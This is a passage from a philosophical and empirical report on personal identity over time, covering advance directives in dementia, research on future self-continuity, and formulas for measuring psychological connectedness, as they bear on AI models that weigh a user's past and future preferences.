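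Another worry is moral blackmail, since people sometimes do favours so that others will owe them. Pettigrew replies that giving something up in the hope of a return is an investment, not a sacrifice, and that investments create no such debt. This protects Roshni from a manipulative relative, but it weakens the case for Blandine's past selves. If the grandmother taught Roshni *so that* she would go to university, then by Pettigrew's own test her teaching was not a sacrifice. If the younger Blandine practised so that she would become a musician, she seems to have been investing too. Pettigrew avoids this result by supposing that her past selves worked to put her in a good position to choose, but then they have little to complain about if she chooses physics. His principle therefore gives the least support to single-minded ambitions, which seemed to have the strongest claim.

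Even where a person owes something to a past self, an assistant would need to know how much. In a later summary, Pettigrew accepts that these duties don't determine exactly how much weight each self is owed.

### Dementia and advance directives

People who expect to lose the ability to make medical decisions can leave instructions for whoever will decide for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* calls such instructions an *advance directive*. In the hardest cases, a healthy person refused all life-prolonging treatment in the event of dementia, but the patient with dementia is content and wants to live.

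Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues that respect for a patient's autonomy requires following a directive the patient wrote before developing dementia. He holds that autonomy allows people to shape their lives according to their own character and convictions, and that the way a life ends is part of its shape. A patient with serious dementia can no longer direct a life by a coherent set of values, so the patient's present wishes can't cancel what the earlier person decided. Dworkin calls this earlier authority *precedent autonomy*. He rejects the view that we respect people's choices only because they usually know their own interests best, since we also let people smoke when they themselves think they shouldn't. That view would give a directive little authority, because its author had never lived with dementia when writing it.

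Dworkin's main example is a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. If he needs blood and begs for it while in his right mind, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. But if an accident has temporarily deranged him and he would be appalled on recovering, Dworkin thinks giving him the blood would violate his autonomy, even if he begs just as hard. In both cases he wants the blood and will regret having it, but he is capable of changing his mind only in the first.

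Dworkin accepts that his argument has "austere consequences". It implies that doctors would respect the autonomy of a patient with dementia by denying life-prolonging care, even if the patient pleads for it. He allows that we may have other good reasons to give the care, such as a belief that refusing would be inhumane, but he says acting on them would violate the patient's autonomy.

In later work, Dworkin argued that following the directive can also be better for the patient. He asks us to suppose that Margo, a cheerful woman with Alzheimer's disease, had refused treatment in advance. As *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives* explains, he distinguishes *experiential interests*, which concern how enjoyable life is, from *critical interests*, whose frustration makes a person genuinely worse off. He generally ranks critical interests higher, so Margo's pleasures don't outweigh her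 earlier convictions about how her life should go.

Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replies that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, adds evidence that healthy people often overestimate how much illness or injury would reduce their well-being. Patients usually live for many years after a dementia diagnosis. They often adapt to a life they would once have dreaded, and many forget the values that led them to write the directive. Dresser wants doctors and families to reject options that would be painful or distressing to the patient now. The stakes are high because some supporters of directives want them to cover ordinary food and water, and the Netherlands allows doctors to give lethal drugs to some patients who requested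 this in advance.

The evidence about adaptation undermines some directives more than others. If a woman refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, and she is happy, her reason no longer applies. But her happiness doesn't show that she was mistaken if she refused because she didn't want her life to end in dependence, however cheerful. An assistant could usefully ask people for their reasons when helping them write directives.

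Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes Dworkin's claim that patients with dementia can't form new critical interests. She argues that people can value something without a conception of their life as a whole. To take an invented example, a woman in a care home might insist on helping to lay the tables, take pride in it and feel that she has let people down when she forgets. She couldn't explain how this fits into the story of her life, but she values the work and doesn't only enjoy it. If Jaworska is right, the conflict is often between two sets of values, so the earlier set doesn't win by default.

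Pettigrew (2023), in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, goes further and denies that there is a core self for a later self to betray. He compares people with dementia to the adults with cognitive disabilities at a club he helps to run. The club's members may need help to see what a choice will lead to, but helpers don't replace their aims. He thinks dementia likewise makes people's beliefs about consequences less reliable without making their desires less legitimate. His principle about sacrifices gives earlier selves some say over an estate they built up, but he finds it much less plausible that a lifelong vegetarian's self-denial obliges a later self with dementia to refuse meat.

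### What the weights do to a directive

Dworkin assumes that whoever writes an advance directive is the same person as the later patient, and he says that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if this were false. *Choosing for others as Continuing a Life Story* (2021) describes the resulting objection that, on a psychological theory of identity, the condition that brings a directive into effect may also destroy the identity that gave it authority.

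Connectedness weights produce a gradual version of this problem, even if the patient is strictly identical to the author. Suppose that a woman rates refusing treatment at +10 when she writes her directive, and that it applies only once she has severe dementia. To keep the example simple, suppose that she rates refusal at −3 at every stage of her illness. With invented weights, measured from the present patient, the totals are:

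| Stage of dementia | Weight on the author | Score for refusing treatment | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.8 | 8 − 3 = +5 | No |
| Moderate | 0.4 | 4 − 3 = +1 | No |
| Severe | 0.1 | 1 − 3 = −2 | Yes |

If we weight past selves by psychological connectedness, a person's advance directive has the most influence while she doesn't need it, and a mild current preference outweighs it when she does. People write directives because they expect to change, so a rule that discounts directives for that change defeats their purpose.

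Someone who agrees with Dresser might accept that, but the result depends on how the designer divides the woman's life. If the designer splits her healthy adulthood into four stages, each with a weight of 0.1 and a rating of +10, refusal scores 4 − 3 = +1 and the assistant follows the directive. Measuring connectedness from the directive's author instead gives 10 + 0.1 × (−3) = 9.7, which matches Dworkin's answer but not his reasoning. He discounts the patient's wishes because she can no longer direct her life, whereas the formula discounts them because she has little in common with the author, and it would also discount the wishes of a healthy woman who had changed as much.

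Welfare weighting seems closer to Dresser's view because it leaves out the author, but it also discounts the future welfare of a patient who retains little from one month to the next, since she is only weakly connected to her future self. Suppose a treatment would cause her 5 units of discomfort today and give her 100 units of contentment over the coming year. If that year had an average weight of 0.04, the contentment would count as only 4 units, and the assistant would advise against the treatment. Nothing in Dresser's argument supports counting a contented year for less because the patient will forget it.

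Ordinary people may also connect identity and authority differently from the formula. In experiments on such cases, participants who judged that a patient's "true self" remained set aside the earlier instructions and followed the patient's current preferences. This makes sense if being the same self gives the patient the right to revise the instructions. The formula gives the instructions more weight when the patient is closely connected to the past self who wrote them.

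### When the person changes back

Some people with bipolar disorder write *self-binding directives* while they are well, asking doctors to admit them to hospital during a future manic episode even if they object at the time. This resembles the case of the temporarily deranged Jehovah's Witness. Unlike most patients with dementia, the person is likely to recover and can then say whether they still agree with the directive.

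The formula can still give the wrong answer. Suppose a man rates admission at +6 when well, before and after the episode, and at −10 while manic. His manic self has a connectedness of 0.7 with each well self, since mania leaves most of his memories and many of his traits intact. Measured from the manic stage, admission scores 0.7 × 6 + 0.7 × 6 − 10 = −1.6, so the assistant would side with the objection. Measured from the time when he wrote the directive, with a connectedness of 0.95 between the two well selves, it scores 6 + 0.95 × 6 − 0.7 × 10 = +4.7. Most people who accept self-binding directives would want the second answer because mania impairs his judgement, but the connectedness figures don't measure that impairment.

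Predicted regret isn't enough to justify overriding him either. Dworkin's competent Witness will regret the transfusion, but he should still get it. It can also be hard to tell a lapse from a change of mind. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and asks for a priest. Brenda was an atheist until Michelangelo's *Pietà* moved her to convert. She is fatally injured on her way home and also asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Bill still holds his old values and is only tempted to act against them, but that Brenda's values have changed. An assistant that saw only the two requests couldn't distinguish them. It would need to know what happened beforehand, and even then it might misread Bill.

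### Predicting what the patient would have wanted

Most people with dementia leave no directive that covers their situation. One proposed tool for such cases is a *personalised patient preference predictor*, a language model that would be trained on a patient's own words to estimate which treatment the patient would have chosen.

Dworkin's argument gives a prediction of what someone would have chosen much less authority than a directive. He describes a family who persuaded a judge to end a man's care by arguing that he had been vigorous and had loved physical activity, so he would not have wanted to go on living. Dworkin thinks such speculation can help to show what is in a patient's best interests, but precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision about the patient's present circumstances. Precedent autonomy lets people shape their own lives, which doesn't entitle others to make whatever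 choice seems most in character for them. A more accurate model wouldn't change this, because even a correct prediction that someone would have signed a directive isn't a decision they made.

If a woman wrote 10,000 messages before her diagnosis and 50 afterwards, the later ones would make up about 0.5% of the training text, so the model would mostly learn to imitate the healthy woman and predict her preferences. Giving recent messages more weight might help in the early stages, but patients with severe dementia may write nothing. Their carers would learn more by watching what they enjoy and what distresses them.

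Even a perfect imitation of the healthy woman would repeat her mistakes. Dresser suggests that many people overestimate how unhappy dementia would make them. If the woman would have refused treatment because of this error, the imitation would refuse it too.

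## How connected do people feel to their future selves, and do they foresee change?

Healthy people who misjudge life with dementia may misjudge their other future selves too. This matters because an assistant that needed connectedness weights would probably start by asking its user how much they expect to have in common with the person they will be in ten years. Psychologists have asked thousands of people similar questions to measure *future self-continuity*, which is how similar or close a person feels to their future self. They mostly want to know whether the feeling makes people save, study or exercise, rather than how many of Parfit's links will survive.

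### How psychologists ask

The best-known measure shows people seven pairs of circles, from two that don't touch to two that overlap almost completely. One circle stands for the person now and the other for the person in ten years, and people pick the pair that best fits how similar they feel to that future self. The psychologists Daniel Bartels and Lance Rips devised a second measure, which asks people to think about their personality, temperament, likes and dislikes, beliefs, values, ambitions, goals and ideals. They then rate their connectedness to the person they expect to be in five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Other researchers use a ten-item questionnaire, which *The effect of future self-continuity on intertemporal decision making* describes. Four items concern similarity, three how vividly people can imagine their future self, and three how much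 they like that self.

Similarity, closeness and vividness do not always go together. A man may picture himself at 70 in detail, because he expects to look like his father, and still feel that he will have little in common with his older self. The wording of the question also affects how well the answers predict people's choices. In one test, 65 Stanford students rated their future selves and, at least a week later, chose between small immediate rewards and larger delayed ones. The number of delayed rewards they chose had a correlation of 0.42 with felt similarity and 0.30 with felt connectedness, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. How much the students said they cared about their future self, or liked it, had no reliable relationship with their choices.

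*Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap*, a virtual-reality experiment, separated closeness from similarity more sharply. Strengthening people's sense of connectedness made them more likely to carry out their intentions, but the helpful combination was feeling connected to the future self and unlike it. That makes sense for people trying to change, such as a smoker who hopes to become someone different by quitting. Parfit said much the same about using hypnosis to get rid of his laziness.

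The average score in a 2016 survey of 6,394 American adults was 68 on the 0 to 100 scale. The median was 80 and the most common answer was 100, but answers also clustered at 0 and in the middle. Some people may have used the scale to answer "the same", "different" or "no idea" instead of estimating a proportion. An assistant that took the scores literally would give the median person's self in five years a weight of 0.8, compared with 0.1 in Ahmed's illustration.

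Older people feel more continuous with their future selves. Scores in the American survey rose steadily with age, as Rutt and Löckenhoff had also found in 2016. *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span* summarises a systematic review that links this feeling to older adults' more stable personalities and more coherent life stories, so the feeling may be accurate. However, the review found only three studies that directly tested age and future self-continuity. A survey that compares people of different ages at one time also can't separate the effects of growing older from those of belonging to an earlier generation.

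### Does feeling connected make people patient?

People who feel similar to their future selves tend to have more money. Among 155 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area, felt similarity correlated with total assets at 0.34, or 0.23 after adjusting for age, but did not correlate reliably with debts. In the national survey, the link with savings was small but remained after adjusting for income, education, financial knowledge and saving habits. People one standard deviation above average in felt similarity were 3.4 percentage points more likely to have at least $1,000 saved.

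The causation behind these correlations could easily run the other way. Someone with a secure job and a paid-off house has better reason than someone about to be evicted to expect to be much the same person in five years.

Five studies that Bartels and Rips published in 2010 bear more directly on the philosophical claim. In some, participants rated how connected they would be to their future selves after various intervals and chose between earlier and later rewards. They discounted more steeply over the intervals in which they expected to change more. In others, participants considered a fictional person about to go through a major change and preferred that the person receive benefits before it. So at least some people discount roughly as Parfit thought a rational person might, and Ahmed showed that this kind of discounting can be exploited.

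In a 2011 paper, Bartels and Oleg Urminsky then tried to change how connected people feel to their future selves. Students close to graduating read a passage saying that people's identity changes either a great deal or hardly at all at graduation. Those who read about great change were less willing to wait for a larger reward. Because the passages were randomly assigned, this is evidence that they affected the students' choices, at least over the few minutes between reading and choosing.

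In 2015, the same two researchers argued that feeling connected reduces spending only when people also think about what else the money could buy. A 2026 replication attempt by Chandler and Kline Struhl did not support this claim, according to *To Know and to Care*, an entry in the replication atlas of the open-science group FORRT. Reminding people of other uses for their money made them less willing to buy, but the effect didn't depend on how connected they felt to their future selves. The attempt did not test the graduation experiment.

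The evidence has also weakened for an earlier finding that people who saw their present and future selves as similar had higher well-being ten years later. FORRT's *Identity Over Time* reports that Weidmann and colleagues (2024) got the same result in the original data and in a second sample when they used the original method, which measures similarity by subtracting one self-rating from another. When they used better methods, the effect vanished in both samples. Subtraction is crude because it treats an expected fall from 10 to 8 like one from 3 to 1. It can also make the effect of a rating look like the effect of a difference. If people who think poorly of themselves now expect to improve, their differences will be large, and they may be unhappy in ten years because of their initial low opinion of themselves.

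### Seeing an older face

To strengthen future self-continuity, researchers either ask people to imagine their future self, for example by writing it a letter, or show them a picture of it. Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues made the best-known pictures for *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011), using software to age photographs of young adults to about 65 or 70. They ran four experiments. In the table, *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations.

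| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Own aged or current face in a virtual mirror | $172 or $80 of an imagined $1,000 put towards retirement | 0.52 |
| 2 | 21 | Own aged face or another person's | More patience with own face, over three tasks | not given |
| 3a | 42 | Aged or current photo that smiled and frowned | 6.8% or 5.2% of pay saved | 0.77 |
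| 3b | 40 | Aged or current photo with a neutral expression | 6.2% or 4.4% of pay saved | 0.74 |

All four results are in the same direction, but each is fragile. Study 1 reached significance only in a one-sided test, and study 2 narrowly missed it. In study 3a, the aged face smiled when participants moved a slider towards saving more and the current face smiled when they moved it towards saving less, so participants may have followed the smile. Study 3b removed this problem by keeping the expressions neutral. The choices were all hypothetical except in a short-term task in study 2, where participants received a third of the reward they had picked in one randomly chosen question.

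Only study 3b measured how similar people felt to their future selves. Participants who saw their aged face scored 4.39 on the seven-point circles scale, and those who saw their current face scored 3.25. The difference was large but narrowly missed statistical significance, with 38 people in the final analysis. A statistical analysis suggested that felt similarity explained the extra saving. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers randomised only the photo, which could have raised both felt similarity and saving by, for example, making people think about old age in general.

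In 2018, some of the same researchers ran an experiment with the photos on all 48,853 clients of a Mexican pension fund who used a particular savings app (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023, *Saving for retirement*). For a month, half received messages inviting them to take a selfie and see themselves about twenty years older. The page then asked how much they wanted to save so that the person in the picture could live well. The other half received ordinary reminders to save.

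The photos had no significant effect on either of the main outcomes the researchers had specified in advance, which were signing up for regular deposits and making any voluntary contribution. They did increase the share of people making one-off contributions, from 1.5% of the control group to 1.7% of the treatment group, or 57 extra people out of more than 24,000. The researchers added this outcome afterwards because so few Mexicans contribute anything. Only 28% of the treatment group took a selfie, so if the whole difference came from them, the increase among people who saw their aged face was about 0.8 percentage points. The programme still looked like good value because messages cost almost nothing, and the researchers estimated that each peso spent on a wider rollout would bring in about 470 pesos of savings. But the trial tracked money and not feelings, so it is more useful for planning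 savings policy than for learning whether pictures bring people closer to their future selves.

Saving and feeling close to one's future self may even move in opposite directions. Yeung and Chung (2025), in *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, randomly assigned 203 workers in Hong Kong to see either an aged or a current photo of themselves. The aged photos provoked more negative emotions, which were associated with feeling less close to the future self. A person may save more because the aged photo frightened them, and an assistant that inferred closeness from their saving would wrongly conclude that they felt closer to their future self.

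Letters have done worse than photos in careful retests. *Letters to our Future Selves?* reports two large preregistered replications of experiments in which writing to one's future self had reduced delinquent choices and risky investments, and the results cast doubt on both effects. Some other exercises do seem to change people's sense of their future selves. In *Looking Back From the Future*, participants used virtual reality to take the perspective of their older self, and their future self-continuity rose. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which high-school students received daily messages from a social media account whose profile picture was their own aged face. Their future selves became only 0.26 points more vivid to them, but this increase statistically accounted for a fall in their self-reported delinquency.

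In a related technique, *episodic future thinking*, people imagine specific events in their future, such as a planned holiday. A meta-analysis by Rösch et al. (2021), which included about five times as many studies as an earlier one, describes rapidly accumulating evidence that the technique makes people more willing to wait for money. This is stronger support than any single avatar study offers, but it supports a different idea. Someone who imagines a holiday in detail may wait for the money because the holiday has become more attractive, without feeling any closer to their future self.

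### Talking to an AI version of your future self

*Future You* (2024), a project led from the MIT Media Lab, tested a website where young adults chatted with a language model that simulated them at age 60. Users first answered questions about their lives and goals. The system then wrote a fictional life story connecting their present to their old age, and gave the character an aged version of their photo. After a short conversation, users reported less anxiety and more future self-continuity.

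*Future You* (2025), a follow-up, found that text, voice and a photorealistic talking avatar all raised future self-continuity compared with a control condition. It concludes that expensive avatars are unnecessary as long as the conversation is personal and fits the user's life over time. If so, any assistant with detailed knowledge of its user could have the same effect in an ordinary text chat, perhaps unintentionally. For example, it might often remind Alice how pleased she will be at 60 that she kept up her Spanish.

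People who feel anxious about the future may well benefit from such a conversation. But the ratings afterwards are a flawed measure of connectedness, because the character is one guess about how the user's life might go, based on what the user hopes for. Suppose a medical student talks for half an hour with a contented retired surgeon who has her name and face. She may feel very close to her future self afterwards. If she then fails her exams and becomes a teacher, the self she felt close to will never exist, and she will have learned nothing from the conversation about how much she shares with the retired teacher.

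### The end of history illusion

An assistant could try to correct for such mistakes if people made them in a predictable direction. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) provides the best-known evidence that they do, drawing on more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants reported how much their personality, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, while others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. The study then compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, because both concern the decade between 30 and 40. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. They seemed to believe that they had changed a lot in the past but would change little in the future.

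One of the studies measured the mistake in dollars. Participants would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Other participants would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform today.

A serious weakness of the main comparison is that the forecasts and the memories come from different people. If 40-year-olds exaggerate how much they have changed, perhaps because they like to think they have grown, the gap would appear even if 30-year-olds predicted their own change perfectly. The researchers checked this for personality using a panel study that had measured the same adults twice, about a decade apart. The measured change was closer to the remembered change than to the predicted change. This answers the objection well for personality, but the check didn't cover values or tastes.

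Asking the same people about both their past and their future also helps. In one study in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, each participant reported how much they had changed in the last year and how much they expected to change in the next. Differences between groups of people can't explain a gap between these answers, but faulty memory still can. Only a study that records a forecast, waits, and then measures the same person again avoids both problems.

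Even then, a forecast of little change need not be a mistake. Suppose ten people each rate their liking for spicy food at 4 out of 7. Over the next decade, five will move up to 6 and five will move down to 2, but none of them knows which way they will go. The best single forecast for each is 4, so all ten predict no change. Ten years later, they all correctly remember a change of two points. A researcher who compared the forecasts with the memories would find an end of history illusion, even though nobody had made an avoidable error. The concert prices are harder to explain this way, because people who know their tastes may change should pay less for a ticket whose value depends on their tastes staying the same.

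People may also be relying on what they know about ageing. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years, but expected no further change in the next ten. This roughly matches how people change on average, since a meta-analysis found that openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age. But the match is much better for a 20-year-old than for a 38-year-old, whose past ten years fall entirely within the level period, so knowledge of ageing can't fully explain these beliefs. An average can also stay level while individuals change, as in the spicy food example.

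In a newer and much larger study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics generally change between the ages of 15 and 90. These included the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and 20 others, such as health, income and self-esteem. Participants rated the Big Five as changing less than nearly everything else. The researchers then estimated the real changes from eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. Average personality changed about as much as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem did, and often more.

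Participants in that study were describing people in general, so the study doesn't show that anyone misjudges their own future. But it is relevant to the 0 to 100 scale, which lists personality and temperament first among the characteristics to consider. If people wrongly think personality is the most fixed thing about them, their scores will tend to be too high.

### Thirteen weeks of changing preferences

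For an assistant, knowing how quickly everyday preferences change is more useful than decades of personality data. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected data on these changes to build a realistic test of whether AI models notice that a user has changed. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated the same 52 preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as food, exercise and daily routine, and others concerned values, such as risk, planning and helping others. Participants also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, picked six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated those too. At the next survey, they said whether it had happened and rated the six again. The surveys produced 83,024 ratings.

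Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This was true of 17.5% of the 470 events that took place or were under way and had complete ratings, or about 82 events. In those cases, the ratings that moved did so by 3.6 points on average, which is more than half the length of the scale. The result depends heavily on what counts as a change:

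| Smallest movement that counts | Share of events after which two to five of the six ratings changed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

The share of new experiences that appear to change people ranges from most in the top row to hardly any in the bottom row. Even in the events that met the three-point standard, an average of only 2.6 of the six preferences moved that far. Participants had picked those six because they expected them to be affected, so their other preferences probably moved less.

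It is also unclear how much of the movement the events caused. People often answer the same question differently the second time even when nothing has happened, because they are tired, in a better mood or reading the scale differently. The natural baseline would be events that participants planned and then postponed or cancelled. The surveys recorded these, but the 17.5% figure excludes them. Two weeks is too short to tell a new taste from a passing enthusiasm. The participants were an unusual group, since nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

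The forecasts may be the most valuable part of the data for this report. At the start, participants predicted how they would rate each of the 52 preferences two, four, six, eight, ten and twelve weeks later, and they revised these predictions in later surveys. The end of history research mostly lacked this design, in which the same person makes a forecast and then lives through the period it covers. When a rating missed an earlier forecast by two points or more, participants could explain why. Li and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to test directly for *projection bias*, the tendency of people to expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will, but give no figure for how accurate the forecasts were.

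As in the example of the ten people and spicy food, people in this test may forecast less change than their later ratings show. Projection bias would cause this, but so would honest uncertainty about which way they will change. Errors in a predictable direction would be better evidence of bias. For example, if people about to take up running usually underestimated how much they would come to like exercise, an assistant could correct for that. The test could also check whether people's forecasts are more accurate than assuming that every rating will stay the same. If they aren't, an assistant would gain little by asking its user what they will want in three months.

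### What the feeling can tell an assistant

Felt continuity differs from psychological connectedness even when people report it honestly. The circles measure an overall impression of similarity. The 0 to 100 scale covers traits, values and goals but not memories, which are among the most important of Parfit's links. Someone in the early stages of dementia might give a score of 90 because they expect to remain kind, stubborn and fond of music, yet lose most of their memories within five years. The answer is also a prediction. How much Alice at 35 shares with Alice at 75 depends on the next forty years, so her feelings today can't determine it.

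How connected people feel to their future selves can also change while their actual psychological connections stay the same. Suppose an assistant converted scores on the circles scale into weights, with the lowest score as 0 and the highest as 1. In Hershfield and colleagues' last experiment, the average weight would be about 0.38 for people who had seen their current face and 0.57 for people who had seen their aged one. For Aneri, who was choosing between police work and conservation, the better choice changes from conservation to police work at a weight of 0.4. The assistant might therefore recommend conservation, show her a picture of herself with grey hair, and then recommend police work, even though her memories, values and plans had not changed.

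Feeling connected to a future self could make a person more connected to it, because Parfit counted the link between an intention and the later act that carries it out. If a conversation with her future self leads Alice to start learning Spanish, and she is still learning it ten years later because of that decision, the feeling has produced a real link between her earlier and later selves. The experiment on people who felt connected but dissimilar suggests this can happen. A high score might therefore be partly self-fulfilling, though it would take years of observation to find out how far.

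Felt continuity is probably better evidence of how much a person cares about their future. Bartels and Rips found that people's patience followed their own sense of how much they would change, whether or not that sense was accurate. That makes felt continuity useful to an assistant that acts on its client's own priorities, as a lawyer does. But even the strongest of the Stanford students' correlations, 0.42, leaves more than 80% of the variation in their patience unexplained, and that study used small sums and delays of a few weeks. Alice's assistant will learn more about whether she would give up five years of sailing for a comfortable old age by asking her directly than by asking her to choose a pair of circles.

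## Can connectedness be turned into a number?

The circles and the 0 to 100 scale produce a number by asking people how connected they feel. An assistant could also calculate one, by comparing what Alice is like at two different times. The main options are these:

| Method | Data needed | Calculation | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the person | One answer on a scale | Rescale the answer to run from 0 to 1 | The feeling can change while the links stay the same |
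| Counting kept links | A list of memories, beliefs, values and traits, checked again later | Links kept divided by links listed | The result depends on what is on the list |
| Distance between profiles | The same ratings of preferences or traits at both times | Average difference between the two sets of ratings | People answer inconsistently even when they haven't changed |
| Information theory | A full description of the person, and of who else shares each part | Share of the description that the later self carries, with less credit for common parts | The common parts may be the ones that matter most |

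Only the first method works with data from a single date. When Alice is 35, nobody has any data on Alice at 75, so her assistant could calculate her connectedness to past selves but would have to forecast it for future ones.

### Counting what a person keeps

Suppose the assistant lists ten of Alice's memories, ten beliefs, ten values and ten traits when she is 35. At 45 she still has two of the memories, eight of the beliefs, nine of the values and nine of the traits. That is 28 links out of 40, or 0.7. If the assistant had listed forty memories and she had still kept a fifth of them, the total would be 34 out of 70, or 0.49. The longer list would have reduced her weight by almost a third, even though Alice herself would be no different.

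Parfit admitted in a note that there are many ways to count direct connections. Giving each kind of link a fixed share of the total would stop the length of the list from mattering, but someone would have to choose the shares. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3*, More ranks memories of facts and events lowest, ordinary beliefs just above them, and values and long-term projects highest. He thinks that if he woke up with Winston Churchill's memories of wartime speeches but was still timid and bored by politics, he would be himself with some of Churchill's memories added. He doesn't put numbers on the ranking because he thinks they would be falsely precise.

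More also describes a case that an assistant would find hard to judge from its records. Sarah intends to read all of Aristotle but gives up. A fanatical admirer of Aristotle then imprisons her and forces her to read the works on pain of death. Her reading matches her old intention, but the intention didn't cause it, so the two aren't psychologically connected. An assistant that saw only her reading history would count them as connected.

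Values are hard to measure for a similar reason. Following the philosopher Stephen White, More holds that a desire is usually one of a person's values only if many of their other desires support it. A man's craving for alcohol may be his strongest desire, yet it conflicts with his wishes to be healthy, keep his job and get on with his family. His purchases would reveal the craving much more clearly than his values.

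### Separating change from noise

Comparing profiles avoids having to decide whether a link has survived. Alice rates the same fifty preferences from 1 to 7 at 35 and again at 45, and the assistant measures how much the ratings have changed. Some of that change will be noise, which the assistant can estimate by asking her to repeat the ratings after two weeks, when her preferences have probably not changed much. Li and colleagues' HorizonBench surveys could provide this kind of baseline.

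Suppose the average squared difference between her ratings is 1 over two weeks and 2.5 over ten years. (The calculation uses squares because the squared effects of independent errors and real changes add up on average.) Then about 1 of the 2.5 is noise and 1.5 is real change. To turn this into a weight, the assistant also needs a figure for having nothing in common. One choice is the average squared difference between Alice and a stranger, which we can suppose is 5:

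**c = (stranger − ten years) / (stranger − two weeks) = (5 − 2.5) / (5 − 1) = 0.625**

Without the correction, the denominator would be 5 and Alice would score 0.5. Psychologists often correct correlations in the same way, by dividing the long-term correlation by the short-term one. If the correlation is 0.5 over ten years and 0.8 over two weeks, the corrected figure is again 0.625.

The correction can be too small or too large. If Alice remembers her first answers and repeats them, the two-week test will underestimate the noise, and she will seem to have changed more than she has. If she has a baby between the two tests, the noise estimate will include real changes, and she will seem to have changed less than she has.

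The choice of zero point changes the result even more. When zero is set by comparison with a stranger, preferences that nearly everyone shares don't raise Alice's score. If zero instead means the largest difference the scale allows, which is 6 points or 36 when squared, the same data give (36 − 2.5) / (36 − 1) = 0.96. More data wouldn't show whether 0.625 or 0.96 was correct, because the two figures measure different things.

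An assistant could use long-term data to make forecasts about personality traits. In 2000, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio published a meta-analysis of 152 studies that had tested the same people more than once. The correlation between tests about seven years apart was 0.54 for people of college age, 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. Dividing these figures by an assumed two-week correlation of 0.85 gives corrected values of about 0.64, 0.75 and 0.87. Researchers have mostly followed people's values over shorter periods, and they generally find moderate to high stability in those too.

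These correlations measure whether people keep their position relative to others. If everyone became more conscientious by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect even though everyone had changed. So high correlations are compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that average personality changes about as much as health and income do.

Multiplying seven-year figures together to estimate stability into old age would also be risky. A stability of 0.8 per seven years would leave 0.26 after forty-two years. But if part of someone's personality hardly changes, the true figure will level off well above that, for the same reason that Ahmed's mixture of fast and slow links does.

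### Eigenism's formula

Hendrycks takes the discount for common features much further in Eigenism. He built the theory mainly for AI systems and then extended it to humans. An AI system's identity is a practical problem because a developer can run a thousand copies of it and delete 999 an hour later.

He describes an identity as a pattern made up of informational tiles, such as memories, skills and values. A simple measure of connectedness would be *mutual information*, which is how much knowing about one thing tells you about another. But nearly all language models know English and basic logic, so by this measure they would all be closely connected. Hendrycks therefore uses *Shapley mutual information*. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors according to what each one adds to what the others already provide. An entity's connectedness to a pattern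 is its share of this credit, divided by the total information in the pattern. If the tiles are independent of each other, the formula becomes fairly simple:

**c(u, i) = (1 / H(u)) × the sum, over all tiles X that i shares with u, of H(X) / n(X)**

Here u is the pattern, i is the entity being compared with it, H(u) is the total information in the pattern, H(X) is the information in one tile, and n(X) is the number of entities that carry that tile. Entities that carry the same tile split the credit for it equally. This suits the AI example well, because each of a thousand identical copies gets a thousandth of the credit, and if 999 are deleted, the last one gets all of it and none of the pattern is lost.

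It suits the stages of a human life much less well. Suppose Alice's pattern consists of four private memories and four values that a million people share, and that each contains one bit of information. The pattern then contains eight bits, and her possible later selves score as follows:

| Later self | Calculation | c |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the memories and the values | (4 + 4/1,000,000) / 8 | 0.5000005 |
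| Keeps only the memories | 4 / 8 | 0.5 |
| Keeps only the values | (4/1,000,000) / 8 | 0.0000005 |

Alice could abandon everything she values and her score would hardly change. Even if she doesn't change, she scores only about 0.5, because nearly all the credit for her values goes to the other people who hold them. Rescaling so that an unchanged Alice gets 1 would make the problem more obvious, since the Alice who kept only her memories would also get almost exactly 1.

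Alice's score also depends on what happens to other people. If everyone but Alice and one other person gave up the four values, her score would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 even though she hadn't changed. If her husband remembered the same four events, her credit for them would halve.

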